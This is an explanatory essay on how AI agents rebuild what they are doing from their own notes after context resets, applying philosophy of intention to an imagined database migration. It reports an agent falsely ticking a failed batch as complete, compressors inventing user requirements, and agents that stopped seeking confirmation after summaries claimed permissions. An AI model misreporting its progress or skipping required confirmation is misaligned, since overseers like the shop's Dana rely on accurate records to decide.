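# How AI agents know what they are doing from their own notes after a context reset

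## What does an agent have to go on after its context is cleared?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Developers use agents for jobs that last hours or days, such as rewriting a large program or moving a company's records to another system. A long job produces more text than a model can take into account at once, so the surrounding software eventually clears or replaces the text the agent has been working from. The agent then resumes the job from notes (to-do lists, progress logs and summaries), most of which it wrote earlier.

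An agent that has just read its notes and gone back to work is somewhat like a woman writing a letter, who normally knows she is writing one without looking at her hand. It is also somewhat like a woman who finds a half-finished letter in her own handwriting, remembers nothing about it, and has to read it to learn what she was doing. It is not obvious which of the two the agent resembles more. Whether present agents know or intend anything in the full sense is a separate dispute, though some of the arguments depend on the answer.

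### Agents and context windows

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is an operation the model can call, such as running a command, opening a file or querying a database. The model writes a tool call, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text so far, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. The loop usually ends when the model writes an answer that contains no tool call.

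A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces its next words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of data the model was trained on. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and clearing the window doesn't change them. An agent with an empty window still knows what a database is and how to copy one, but it has no information about the particular database it was working on or about having started to copy it.

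Agents fill even large context windows, because every request and every result stays in the text. The biggest current Claude models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) had an agent classify, research, route and answer five customer-support tickets. The first call to the model contained 1,732 tokens and the seventeenth 10,642, an increase of roughly 560 tokens a turn. At that rate a million-token window would last about 1,800 turns. An agent that opens long source files or error logs fills the window in far fewer turns.

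Anthropic's guide describes an effect engineers call context rot, in which the model recalls any given part of its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, even below the hard limit. The usual architecture relates every token to every other, so ten times as much text makes a hundred times as many pairs. Developers therefore have a reason to shorten the text well before the window is full. A reset is any point at which the software clears or replaces the agent's working text, and it is either a compaction or a fresh start.

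### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's working text with a summary, and the run continues. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, the company's servers do this when the conversation reaches a set length, which is 150,000 tokens by default. The code example in OpenAI's *Compaction* uses 200,000. Anthropic's newer *Compaction overview* recommends that, where the option is available, the developer's own code request the summary at a point the developer chooses.

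Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, write the condition as a formula. Compaction starts when

C − |h| < T

where C is the size of the window, |h| the length of the history so far, and T a reserve that leaves room for the summary. For the smaller of the two agents they trained, C was 64,000 tokens and T was 10,240, so compaction set in at around 54,000.

Next, the software adds an instruction to the end of the history, and a model called the compressor, often the agent's own model, writes the summary. Li and colleagues instruct it to preserve the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. Anthropic's default instruction is looser. It tells the compressor to include whatever would help, including the state, next steps and lessons learned, and is worded as if the compressor will continue the task itself.

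The software then drops the old text. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the new working text consists of the standing instructions, the summary, and the last two steps of the run word for word. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets its summary and the five files it opened most recently. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software also reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after each compaction. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation survives only if the compressor keeps it.

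After that, the agent takes its next step. In Navid's second run of the ticket experiment, with the threshold set at 5,000 tokens to force compaction, the first compaction came after two tickets. A single summary block replaced fifteen messages, and the next call to the model was down to 2,087 tokens. The summary restated the task, then listed each finished ticket with its category, priority and team under the heading "Completed so far (2 of 5)". It also recorded that the knowledge base has no category for shipping problems. The last item was the next step, fetching the third ticket, which the agent then did.

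The second compaction came after the agent had fetched the fifth ticket but before it had started working on it. This time the compressor's summary included a plan for how to classify the ticket, what to search for, and where to send it. The compressor was working partly from its first summary, and it left out a tracking number that the first summary had included. The agent still finished all five tickets, and it processed 69,095 input tokens in total, compared with 109,269 without compaction.

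Text removed from the context window can still be kept on disk. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the complete log of a run outside the window and lets the software fetch parts of it later. The engineers built it because summaries and memory files involve irreversible decisions about what to keep, and nobody can be sure in advance which details a later step will need. Without such a log, an agent that needs more information than its summary contains has to inspect the work itself.

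### The fresh start

In a fresh start, the software opens a new session whose context window holds only the standing instructions and any files the software loads automatically. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, say each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a tool that gives the model a directory of files that outlasts the session. The model can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete files there, and the developer's program carries out each request. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic automatically adds the instruction "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." In the same text, Anthropic tells the model to record its status and progress as it works, and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment, so it risks losing any progress it hasn't saved in the directory.

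Sessions tend to start the same way. The agent lists the directory's file names and sizes, then reads the files that look relevant before starting the task. For software projects that need many sessions, Anthropic recommends laying out those files deliberately. Before any substantive work, an initializer session sets up a progress log, a checklist of the features the finished program must have, and a pointer to any start-up script. AI Engineer (2026) describes the same pattern but adds a Git repository (a store of every saved version of the project's files) and a flag on each feature to record whether it passes its tests.

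In every later session, the agent reads the log and the checklist, works on one feature at a time, and updates the log before the session ends with what it completed and what remains. Anthropic says the agent should mark a feature complete only once an end-to-end test confirms that it works, not as soon as it has written the code. Otherwise the next session, which starts from the log, would begin with a false record of what is finished.

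Anthropic has described compaction as the same agent continuing with a shortened history, and a fresh start as a new agent taking over with a file that describes the current state of the work and the next steps. The model's weights can be identical in both cases. The difference between "the same agent" and "a new agent" is then mostly how much text carries over, which is a weak basis for telling one agent from another.

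Developers choose between compaction and a fresh start for practical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. A fresh start stopped this, but compaction did not. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked the habit, so one engineer dropped the fresh starts and relied on compaction alone. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that was kept running for tens of hours. Even with compaction, the agent grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the software now restarts the session every hour.

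### The notes, and who asks for them

Notes here means everything an agent keeps for later use, and an entry is a single item in them, such as a ticked task or a rule. The most familiar kind is the to-do list. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code each item starts as pending, changes to in progress when the agent begins on it, and changes to completed when the work has succeeded. The agent can also delete an item it no longer needs. A progress log is looser and records in order what the agent did, what went wrong and what comes next. A feature checklist describes the finished product, so unlike a log it fixes how much work there is. Compaction produces summaries, which mix all of these. Version history is a by-product of saving work in a system like Git, where every saved change has a date and usually a line of explanation. Agents also keep scratch files of figures, maps and half-formed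 plans.

Some software sorts an agent's notes by their use. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, has a note tool with six labels: facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints. A new note can supersede an old one, so that the agent next sees the corrected figure instead of the wrong one.

Agents vary in how much of this they do unasked. Claude Code creates to-do lists for most jobs with three or more steps without being asked. It also saves build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences in a set of files called auto memory when it judges that they will be useful later, and in some sessions it saves nothing. Anthropic's guide describes an agent that played the game *Pokémon* and kept a running tally of its training, maps of the places it had explored and notes on which attacks worked against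 which opponents. Nobody had told it how to organise its memory. After a reset it read these notes and continued training sequences that took hours. Such note-taking is not entirely unprompted, though, since developers supply the tools for it and often a general encouragement to use them.

The agent writes other notes because the software requires them. For example, it stops work to write a compaction summary when the program calls for one. In *Is this machine playing?* the agent receives this message before each hourly restart: "You will be reset in 5 minutes. Update your workspace memory files now." The strictest requirement is in *CarryOn* (2026), where the agent must attach a record of at most 128 tokens to every response, with fields for what is done, what is open and what comes next. Users also write some of the text that an agent reads as notes. In Claude Code, they write the instruction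 files loaded at the start of each session, and they can edit the agent's auto memory because it is plain text.

How well a note works depends partly on whether anyone has specified what it should contain. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports a test in which an agent moves 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time, discovers a setting along the way that it must keep using, starts a job that will take hours, and then has to stop. On resuming, it must give the job's identification number, the number of tables already moved, the next table in the plan, and the setting. Agents that still had their full history got everything right in 20, 19 and 20 out of 20 runs for 10, 50 and 200 tables respectively. Agents that had only a note, written as they saw fit, did so in 20, 15 and 1.

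The problem was that the agent left out a fact it could easily work out from the history but could not recover once the history was gone. This happened more often with longer histories. The test used one model and an invented task, so the exact figures will not carry over to other agents. But a fall from 20 to 1 is too large to be noise, and it suggests that an agent in the middle of a job can be a poor judge of what it will need to be told later.

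### The order records

One imaginary case will serve for the rest of the discussion. An agent is moving a shop's order records from an old database to a new one. The records cover three years, and the agent copies them in 36 batches, one for each month. It keeps a list, which at the moment looks like this:

- Copy batch 1 to copy batch 22: 22 separate items, all ticked.
- Copy batch 23: the next item, not ticked.
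- Copy batch 24 to copy batch 36: not ticked.
- Rule: do not switch live traffic to the new database until Dana confirms.

Live traffic means the orders that customers are placing now. Until the switch, the shop's website keeps using the old database, so a mistake in the new one harms nobody. Dana works for the shop and makes the final decision on when to switch.

The list contains an error. Only 21 batches have arrived in the new database. One of the copies failed without an error message, and the agent ticked the item when the command finished, without checking that the records were there. The agent would have caught this if it had followed Anthropic's rule about testing before ticking.

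The reset then clears the agent's context window. The agent loses the conversation in which the shop's owner explained the job, the 22 copy commands and their results, and whatever it worked out along the way. It still has what its model learned in training, the list, and its standing instructions, which tell it to look at its notes first. It can also query both databases, if it thinks of doing so. It reads the list, sees that the next item is to copy batch 23, and sends the command. If somebody at the shop asks now what it is doing, it will answer that it is moving the order records to the new database.

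The answer is true, and the agent based it on something. How does the agent now know that it is moving the records?

One answer is that the agent has practical knowledge, the kind people have of what they are intentionally doing, without relying on observing themselves. On this view, the agent read the list, adopted the project and is carrying it out, and it knows what it is doing because it intends to do it.

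Another answer is that the agent relies on testimony. An earlier self wrote down that the move was under way and how far it had got, and the agent believes that note much as a nurse starting a shift believes what the night nurse wrote on the chart.

The remaining answer is that the agent knows by observation. It infers what it has been doing from the ticks on the list and the batches in the new database, as any outsider with access to the same files could.

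## Which entries report what was done, and which settle what to do?

Whichever of these answers is right, the agent starts from the list, which contains different kinds of entry. A tick beside batch 22 records that the batch has been copied. "Copy batch 23" is an instruction for something not yet done, so nothing in the new database could show it to be false. What the agent can know from its notes depends partly on which kind of entry it is reading.

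### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe leads up to her account of practical knowledge with a case that gives a test for telling the two kinds of entry apart. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. In Searle's version, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the man's list has beans, butter, bacon and bread. If all goes well, the detective's list ends up with the same four words.

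Now suppose the shopper comes home with pork chops instead of bacon. If the detective wrote "bacon", his list is wrong, and he can correct it by crossing the word out and writing "pork chops". The shopper can't correct his mistake by changing his own list, because the list was right and he bought the wrong thing.

Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. When the words and the world don't match, the fault is in the words if they are a report, a description or an explanation, and in what somebody did if they are an order, a request or a promise. The man's shopping list expresses an intention if he wrote it himself and has the role of an order if his wife gave it to him. Anscombe points out that in either case, if he buys margarine instead of butter, the mistake is in his shopping.

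The test is what needs correcting, not whether the words concern the past or the future. "Batch 23 will take ten minutes" is about the future, but if the copy takes an hour, the estimate was wrong and nobody has done anything wrong. The wording doesn't decide it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The shopper's and the detective's lists contain the same words, so a stranger who found both on the pavement couldn't tell which was which.

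This test applies to an agent's notes even if the agent has no intentions in the full sense, because it requires only that there be a right and a wrong way to fix a mismatch.

### Sorting the order records

The 22 ticked items are a report that 22 batches are done. Only 21 are in the new database, so the report is false, and the agent should untick the missing batch.

"Copy batch 23" states an intention, so the list isn't wrong if batch 23 is missing from the new database. The agent runs the next command because the batch is missing. If the agent copied batch 24 by mistake, the error would be in the copying.

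Ticking an item therefore changes its direction of fit. "Copy batch 22" was something to do until the agent ticked it, and then it became a record of something done. The agent could also make the false tick true by copying the missing batch. A detective shouldn't slip bacon into the man's basket to make his own record true, but the agent can copy the batch because it is the shopper as well as the record keeper. The tick was still false until then, and it could have misled Dana if she had relied on it to decide when to switch.

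The rule about Dana is another person's instruction, which the agent has carried forward. It has the same direction of fit as "copy batch 23". If the agent switches the traffic early, it has done something wrong, and editing the rule afterwards wouldn't correct that. But the agent may not revise the shop's instruction, although it may revise its own plan, for example by copying batch 24 first.

The rule is both an instruction and a report of what a person told the agent, so it can be wrong in a way that the agent's own plan can't. If the shop had said that both Dana and the owner must confirm, an agent that followed its list and waited only for Dana would be disobeying the shop.

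### What compressors write

A compaction summary mixes these kinds of entry more thoroughly than a ticked list does. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from published agent software, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps (18 for decisions, 17 for remaining work). One of the prompts in *FOCUS* (2026) tells the compressor to write down what is established, what is still unknown and what to do next. It warns that the compressor's future self "will trust them as its own record", although what to do next doesn't belong in a record in the detective's sense.

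Min and Chen measured how many summary entries had a source, meaning that a tool output or the previous summary established what the entry contained. They ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps such as those for messages, notes and payments. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. The compaction prompt came from OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, and has five fixed headings. They limited the context window to about 4,000 tokens so that compaction would happen within short tasks. The runs produced 667 summaries.

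| Heading in the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These labels come from an automatic judge, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. It tends to miss sources that exist, so Min and Chen treat the shares as upper bounds, and the true shares may be much lower. They also had language models label a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos more carefully. Their percentages for that sample imply that 53 of 298 entries, or 18%, had no source, while the judge's rates for the two headings would suggest over 40%. The comparison is rough because half the sample came from failed runs.

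At least part of the 86.1% arises because this study doesn't count the user's own instruction as a source, and OpenClaw automatically copies that instruction to the top of each summary's pending requests. The 667 summaries have 1,384 entries under that heading, so about half of those entries should be copies of what the user actually asked for.

Each summary contains around four decisions and to-dos that have no source. Only about a fifth of these are still there in the next summary, so the compressor writes most of them afresh each time.

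Min and Chen then looked at the 44 of 270 runs that failed, setting aside nine in which the benchmark's own solution was faulty. Language models traced the other 35 back from the failed check to the action responsible. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The tool outputs supported four of those entries, contradicted three and gave no support to 22. The failures aren't independent, since nine come from variants of a single task. If each kind of task and each pattern of failure counts once, the action carried out an entry in 15 of 19 cases.

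In one of these tasks, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The compressor turned this into the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent followed it and sent every title in the user's note, including those Leslie hadn't asked for.

Fifteen of the 29 entries went wrong like this, by restating the task with a changed meaning. In five more, the compressor added a reporting requirement that the user hadn't given. For instance, it added "Verify and report the resulting transaction" to a refund request, so the agent submitted a transaction number as its answer. In total, 20 of the 29 entries were wrong about what the user wanted. Three were wrong about facts, such as a payment total that differed from the one the app had returned. The remaining six carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or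 presented a partial result as complete.

### Should a plan have a source?

Min and Chen conclude that after compaction, the agent can't tell which entries the environment established and which the compressor made up, and that it treats both as facts. However, a plan without a source isn't necessarily a bad entry.

The old database can show that batch 23 exists and the new one that it hasn't arrived, but neither can settle whether the agent will copy it next, copy batch 30 instead, or do nothing. The to-do entry "copy batch 23" records an intention to bring about something that hasn't happened yet. We should therefore expect most entries in a properly working to-do list to have no source in the environment.

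The to-dos that the judge passed don't count against this, because an entry passes if it contains any information from the tools, such as a name or a value. "Copy batch 23, which holds 8,412 orders" would pass because a query returned the number, but the number wouldn't provide a source for the decision to copy the batch.

Entries with and without a source were also about equally likely to be correct. In the carefully labelled sample, 92.2% of entries with a source were correct, meaning that following them would break no check, compared with 90.6% of those without one. Only 24 entries were wrong, so the sample could miss a modest difference, but it shows no sign of a large one. Min and Chen also traced only the failed runs. Agents act on to-dos more than on identifiers, and to-dos tend to lack a source, so we would expect many of the entries behind the failures to lack one even if that did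 no harm.

The harm comes from mistaking one kind of entry for another, such as a plan for a fact. If the agent moving the order records had planned to count the rows in every batch, but the compressor wrote "row counts checked", the agent would skip the check after the reset.

The other mistake is to read a guess as the user's wish, as happened with the movie list. The agent carried out its to-do correctly, but the to-do was wrong about what the user had asked for. Because that entry was meant to pass on the user's request, it needed a source, which was the user's message and not the apps. A plan of the agent's own, by contrast, only has to serve the instruction and fit the facts.

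*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports a test close to the rule about Dana. It used ten summaries that each contained an unsupported statement about what the agent had permission to do. Nine came from a task about changing a scheduled job. The agent never asked for confirmation in the 40 runs that began from the original summaries. It asked in 23 of 40 runs when the true state of the permission replaced the unsupported statement, and in 39 of 40 when the true state was added to the summary. The agent did something unauthorised in almost none of the runs, so the damage in this case was mostly that it stopped asking for confirmation.

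The surrounding software can influence how the agent reads a summary, and developers haven't settled on one way of presenting it. *RECAP* (2026) puts the summary in a new message from the user, where the agent would normally expect instructions. One version of *FOCUS* presents it as the agent's own earlier turn. The agent program Hermes, according to Min and Chen, adds a notice telling the agent to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". But no single label is right for a summary that contains both kinds of entry. An agent that took the Hermes notice literally would treat the rule about Dana as background rather than as an instruction.

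### Deleting entries without a source

The remedy that Min and Chen propose is to delete the sourceless entries before the agent sees them. Their program splits each new summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages that bear on each one. It sends the entries and the passages to the judge in a single request, and the judge returns a probability for each entry that it has a source. The program keeps entry k if

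p(k) ≥ 0.5

and deletes it otherwise. It never rewrites anything. It also has to run at every compaction, since the compressor keeps producing new entries of the same sort. What the agent then works from is

P + M + R

where P is the original instructions, word for word, M is the pruned summary, and R is the most recent step of the run.

They tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on 168 further AppWorld tasks and 95 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email. Their main measure was the share of tasks the agent solved in all three of its runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this share rose from 64.3% to 73.2% on AppWorld and from 68.4% to 73.7% on the office tasks. With MiniMax-M3, it rose from 55.4% to 62.5% on AppWorld and from 74.7% to 76.8% on the office tasks. Average success on single attempts rose in three of the four settings and fell by one percentage point in the other.

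The program mostly deletes plans and requests. It kept over 92% of the exact identifiers in every setting, but at best 65% of the open to-dos and 13% of the pending requests. Deleting them helped because P was still there, so the agent reread the original instruction and made a new plan. This explains why the deletions didn't hurt, even if intentions are valid without a source.

In one AppWorld task, for example, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log for today, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or a no for each habit, so the right change was to set meditation to no. The compressor recorded a decision to leave meditation out. In two of three runs with this entry, the agent deleted the meditation line and failed. In the third, it succeeded despite the entry. When the judge gave the entry a score of 0.15 and the program deleted it, the agent went back to the user's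 words, set meditation to no, and succeeded every time.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from cases like this. Min and Chen looked at ten tasks that the agent solved every time with deletion and failed at least twice without it, and could attribute the failures to a sourceless entry in only four. Having the compressor judge its own entries was less reliable than using a separate judge. Self-judging gave the best result in one setting but did worse than no deletion in the other three.

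Deletion can also remove useful notes. In one task, the compressor had noted that a text message should go only to newly registered people. The judge found no source for the note, so the program deleted it. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of three runs.

### When the agent can't simply decide again

These results suggest that an agent often doesn't need to keep its intentions through a reset. If it still has the instruction and can inspect the work, it can form a new intention that works just as well. Agents in the deletion tests averaged at most 0.1 more steps per task than before, so replanning added very little work. An agent told to move three years of order records could compare the two databases, see that 15 batches were missing, and copy them. It would even find the batch that its list wrongly counts as done.

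But in the example, the agent has lost the conversation in which the owner explained the job, so the list is its only record of what the shop wants. If a program deleted every entry without a source in the databases, the agent could still see that the two databases differ, but it would have no instruction to move anything and would lose the rule about Dana, which neither database contains. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that standard tests hide this problem because they have a fixed objective and leave the agent's progress on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops, except rules that exist nowhere else. Min and Chen acknowledge the limit. Each of their tasks consists of one instruction that stays visible, and in a longer conversation the user's earlier messages would have to count as sources.

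An agent also has to remember what it intends to do later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes intentions that are pending, ready to act on, and already acted on. The switch to the new database is pending until Dana confirms. If the agent forgets that it is waiting for her, it may not recognise her message as the signal to switch. Agents find it hard to remember intentions at the right moment. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested eight models on this while they carried out another activity through a simulated week. The best agent, which used the now superseded GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on a measure that counts both missed tasks and false alarms.

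Replanning is hardest when the instruction leaves a choice open. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding agent whose user wanted clean text when copying with the mouse from a terminal program. The agent found a way to intercept the program's own copy function and settled on it, but a compaction occurred before it had written any of the code. The researchers saved the session just before the compaction and continued it many times from that point. With compaction switched off, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. After an ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35.

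In most of the runs that lost the plan, the agent ended up believing that nobody could intercept the copy function from outside. It had raised and answered that doubt before the compaction. In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent raised similar doubts and settled them in favour of the plan every time. After a summary, some agents mistook the compressor's negative verdict for their own finding, and one rejected the plan "as established". The misleading verdicts can't fully explain why agents dropped the plan, though, because Woolford and Suzuki saw no clear link between how negative a summary was and whether the agent kept to the plan.

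They also tried a compaction method that keeps every user message word for word, along with everything the agent wrote outside its private reasoning. The agent then kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs, a higher rate than after a summary. The plan had originally been lost in this session, so these rates don't show how often that happens in general. They do show that an agent can have the user's exact words and still not return to its earlier decision. Woolford and Suzuki draw on a tradition in which an intention is a commitment that an agent doesn't reopen without a new reason. By that standard, an agent that replans after every reset has lost something even when it arrives at the same plan, because it had to reopen a question it had already closed.

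## Can reading its list give an agent practical knowledge of what it is doing?

After a reset, an agent that keeps its old plan and an agent that works out the same plan again will both say, correctly, that they are moving the order records. Neither could have learned this from the two databases alone, because the databases would look the same if the shop had cancelled the move. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without relying on evidence about themselves. If an agent can know its project this way once it has read "copy batch 23", then its list works like a kitchen calendar, which reminds its owner what she is doing without her having to investigate herself.

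The theory is about people, so applying it to an agent assumes that the agent can have intentions. Someone who doubts that present agents can have them can use the theory only to ask what an agent with intentions would know.

### The question "Why?"

Sarah Paul, a philosopher of action, uses a case like this to explain practical knowledge in an interview with 3:16 AM, *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*. Suppose a man is standing on your foot and you ask him what he thinks he is doing. If he replies that he hadn't realised it was your foot, or looks down and agrees that he is standing on it, he isn't doing it intentionally, because if he were, he would have known without looking.

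For Anscombe, intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question doesn't apply if the person answers, "I didn't know I was doing that." It does apply if the person gives a reason, such as "To keep you here," and she allows that someone may also act intentionally for no particular reason. But people sometimes ask "Why?" to get evidence, and an agent with a list can easily give evidence by mistake when asked for a reason. If someone at the shop asks why it is moving the order records, and it replies that 14 batches on its list are still unticked, it has explained why it thinks it is moving them. A reason for moving them would be "So that the website can switch to the new database."

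Reasons of this sort form a series. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, imagines a woman who is moving her hand to crack an egg, cracking the egg to make a soufflé, and making the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. These are four descriptions of what she is doing, and each except the last is a means to the next. The agent's series would run from sending a command, to copying batch 23, to moving the order records. On Anscombe's view, this order of means and ends makes separate movements into one intentional action, and it exists because of how the person acting understands what she is doing.

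### Knowledge as a cause

Anscombe calls knowledge speculative when it comes from the facts it is about, like the detective's knowledge of what the man with the shopping list has bought. Practical knowledge is instead "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she takes from Thomas Aquinas. Schwenkler reads "cause" here as Aristotle's formal cause, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than as a thought that sets Vashti's hand moving. Her movements amount to making a soufflé because she understands them as steps towards one, just as ink marks need more than a certain shape to amount to a sentence. Schwenkler thinks this leaves out that she also uses her knowledge to guide the work.

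Schwenkler thinks the better-known part of the theory, that people have this knowledge "without observation", has had too much attention. It is only a negative description, and it also covers knowledge that isn't practical, such as knowing that your legs are crossed. He also thinks it is too strict if it means that perception can't be among the grounds. Aquinas's God creates without needing any material, but people have to reshape what is already there, and often they have to look at it. Schwenkler thinks a person's knowledge of her action can rest on perception and still be practical, as long as it helps to bring the action about.

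An agent that learns about its project from a file needs something like this concession. It learned about batch 23 by reading, and reading is a way of taking in facts. On a strict view, the agent has practical knowledge only if the reading came before that knowledge and formed no part of its grounds, as when a cook reads a recipe before deciding what to make. On Schwenkler's view, where the agent got the idea matters less than whether the idea now directs the copying.

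### Believing, inferring and deciding

Many philosophers accept that people know their own actions in an unusual way but want a less mysterious explanation. One group holds that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one is doing or will do. David Velleman treats it as a self-fulfilling expectation, because a person who settles in her mind that she will go for a walk thereby gets herself to go. Kieran Setiya calls it a "desire-like belief". On his theory, as Haase (2018) describes it in *Knowing What I Have Done*, a person may form such a belief before she has any evidence that it is true, because she knows how to do the thing and knows that she is able to. Marušić and Schwenkler hold in *Intending is Believing* that to intend something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

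Whether the agent is adopting a project or predicting one would then depend on why it believes it will act. The belief "I am going to copy batch 23" is an intention if the agent holds it because copying the batch is how to finish the move, and a forecast if the agent holds it because unticked items on such lists usually get done.

Paul keeps intention and belief apart. On her account a person first knows what she intends, since she has privileged access to her own mind, and then makes an inference. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, writes it out roughly as follows, where A is any action:

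1. I intend to do A.
2. If I intend to do A, then I am doing A (or will do it).
3. So I am doing A (or will do it).

The inference can be so fast and automatic that the person doesn't notice making it, which would explain why the knowledge seems direct. It works only if she is able to do A, and it helps if she has a history of doing what she intends.

Step 2 is less reliable for an agent that expects a reset, because a reset can make it lose a plan, as often happened in the session that Woolford and Suzuki replayed. If an agent intends to copy batch 36 but expects to lose its context around batch 30, it shouldn't infer that it will copy batch 36 unless it also trusts its notes.

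Some philosophers think the intention itself is a kind of knowledge, distinct from any belief. Lam (2026), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, grants that such knowledge may exist but doubts that it helps. People plainly also have beliefs about what they are intentionally doing, and these beliefs seem justified independently of observation, so the original puzzle remains.

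Richard Moran's account of how we know our own minds is known as agentialism. If somebody asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you normally think about the weather rather than search your memory for signs of a belief, and your conclusion tells you what you believe. Moran holds that you know your belief in such cases by making up your mind. The view extends naturally to intention. An agent that wonders whether it intends to copy batch 23 can consider whether to copy it, using the list as a guide, and once it decides, it knows what it intends. One of the other accounts is still needed to explain how it knows that it is copying batch 23.

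### Taking up the list

The simplest argument that reading can lead to practical knowledge is that people often gain it this way. Someone who sees "dentist, 3 pm" in her calendar then knows that she is going to the dentist, in the same way as if she had remembered it unaided.

Piñeros Glasscock describes a woman who uses her diary differently. Moria often forgets her plans, so she writes each one down as soon as she makes it and treats her entries as irrevocable commands. If she has written that she will go to the gym today, she wouldn't skip it for a million dollars. When asked what she is doing later, she checks the diary and reasons that she wrote "gym", that she generally does what she wrote, and that she is therefore going to the gym. Moria knows this, but only as a spectator would. Piñeros Glasscock calls her knowledge alienated and compares it to that of an addict who knows he will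 smoke today because he knows he is addicted.

In his view, whether Moria's knowledge is alienated depends on whether she takes the decision still to be up to her, not on her use of a diary. Her knowledge would be just as alienated if only a few milliseconds passed between her writing the plan and reading it, and he thinks a person who has to check a calendar can know her plans in the ordinary way.

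So the same entry could give an agent either kind of knowledge. The difference might show in what the agent does when it gets a reason to stop. Suppose Dana writes that the shop has cancelled the new database. An agent that regards the move as its own to continue or drop will stop copying, whereas one in Moria's position would go on because the list has 14 items left. Stopping wouldn't prove that the agent regards the move as its own, since a developer could have built in a rule about cancellations. But going on despite the message would be fairly good evidence that the agent has a spectator's attitude to the move, or no attitude at all.

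Piñeros Glasscock uses Moria to argue against Paul. If step 2 of the inference is just a generalisation about oneself, then everybody knows their own actions as Moria does. If a person accepts step 2 because she is going to carry out her intention, then either she already knows the conclusion, or carrying out the intention is a further action that she must know about by a further inference, and so on without end. Paul suggested to him that a person could assume in the background that she won't change her mind. He answers that someone who can change her mind can't treat the matter as settled because she has made it up. This seems too strict. A woman can be committed to a walk after lunch and also know that she usually keeps such commitments, and it isn't obvious that relying on that knowledge makes her a spectator.

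### Moving the records while nothing moves

Just after a reset, the agent can truly say "I am moving the order records" even though no records are moving, because the present progressive can describe an action that has paused. For example, a woman can be writing a book even on days when she writes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that "he is doing A" doesn't imply that he will succeed or even that he has got very far. Some philosophers extend this to actions that haven't visibly begun, since we can say today that Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday.

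The same feature helps answer a famous objection to Anscombe. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies, and who doesn't know whether the writing is reaching the lower sheets. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't seem to know that he is. Michael Thompson replies that the man can be in the middle of making ten copies, and know it, even though letters are currently appearing on only the top three. Likewise, the agent can be in the middle of moving 36 batches even though an earlier one failed to arrive.

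The agent is moving the records throughout the gap, but it doesn't follow that it knows this the whole time. A sleeping novelist still has her plans stored in her brain, whereas an agent with an empty context window has no information about the order records until it opens the file. In *Intention, Memory for Work and Working Memory*, Wu imagines a neuroscientist who disrupts a person's brain just as we ask why she is doing something, so that she has no intention left to consult. She could only reply, "Um, what am I doing?" Wu concludes that an intention is a kind of memory, and that we can say what we are doing because we have access to it.

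On Wu's account, intentions also keep changing while we act. A general intention to deal with things of some type becomes an intention to deal with a particular one when it turns up. Because the intention changes as the work proceeds, a person can follow her own action without observing it. The list can supply the general intention, and the agent then narrows it from "copy batch 23" to a particular table and a particular command, as it would have done without a reset. If Wu is right about where our access to our actions comes from, the agent lacks that access while it opens the file and regains it once it is working from the plan.

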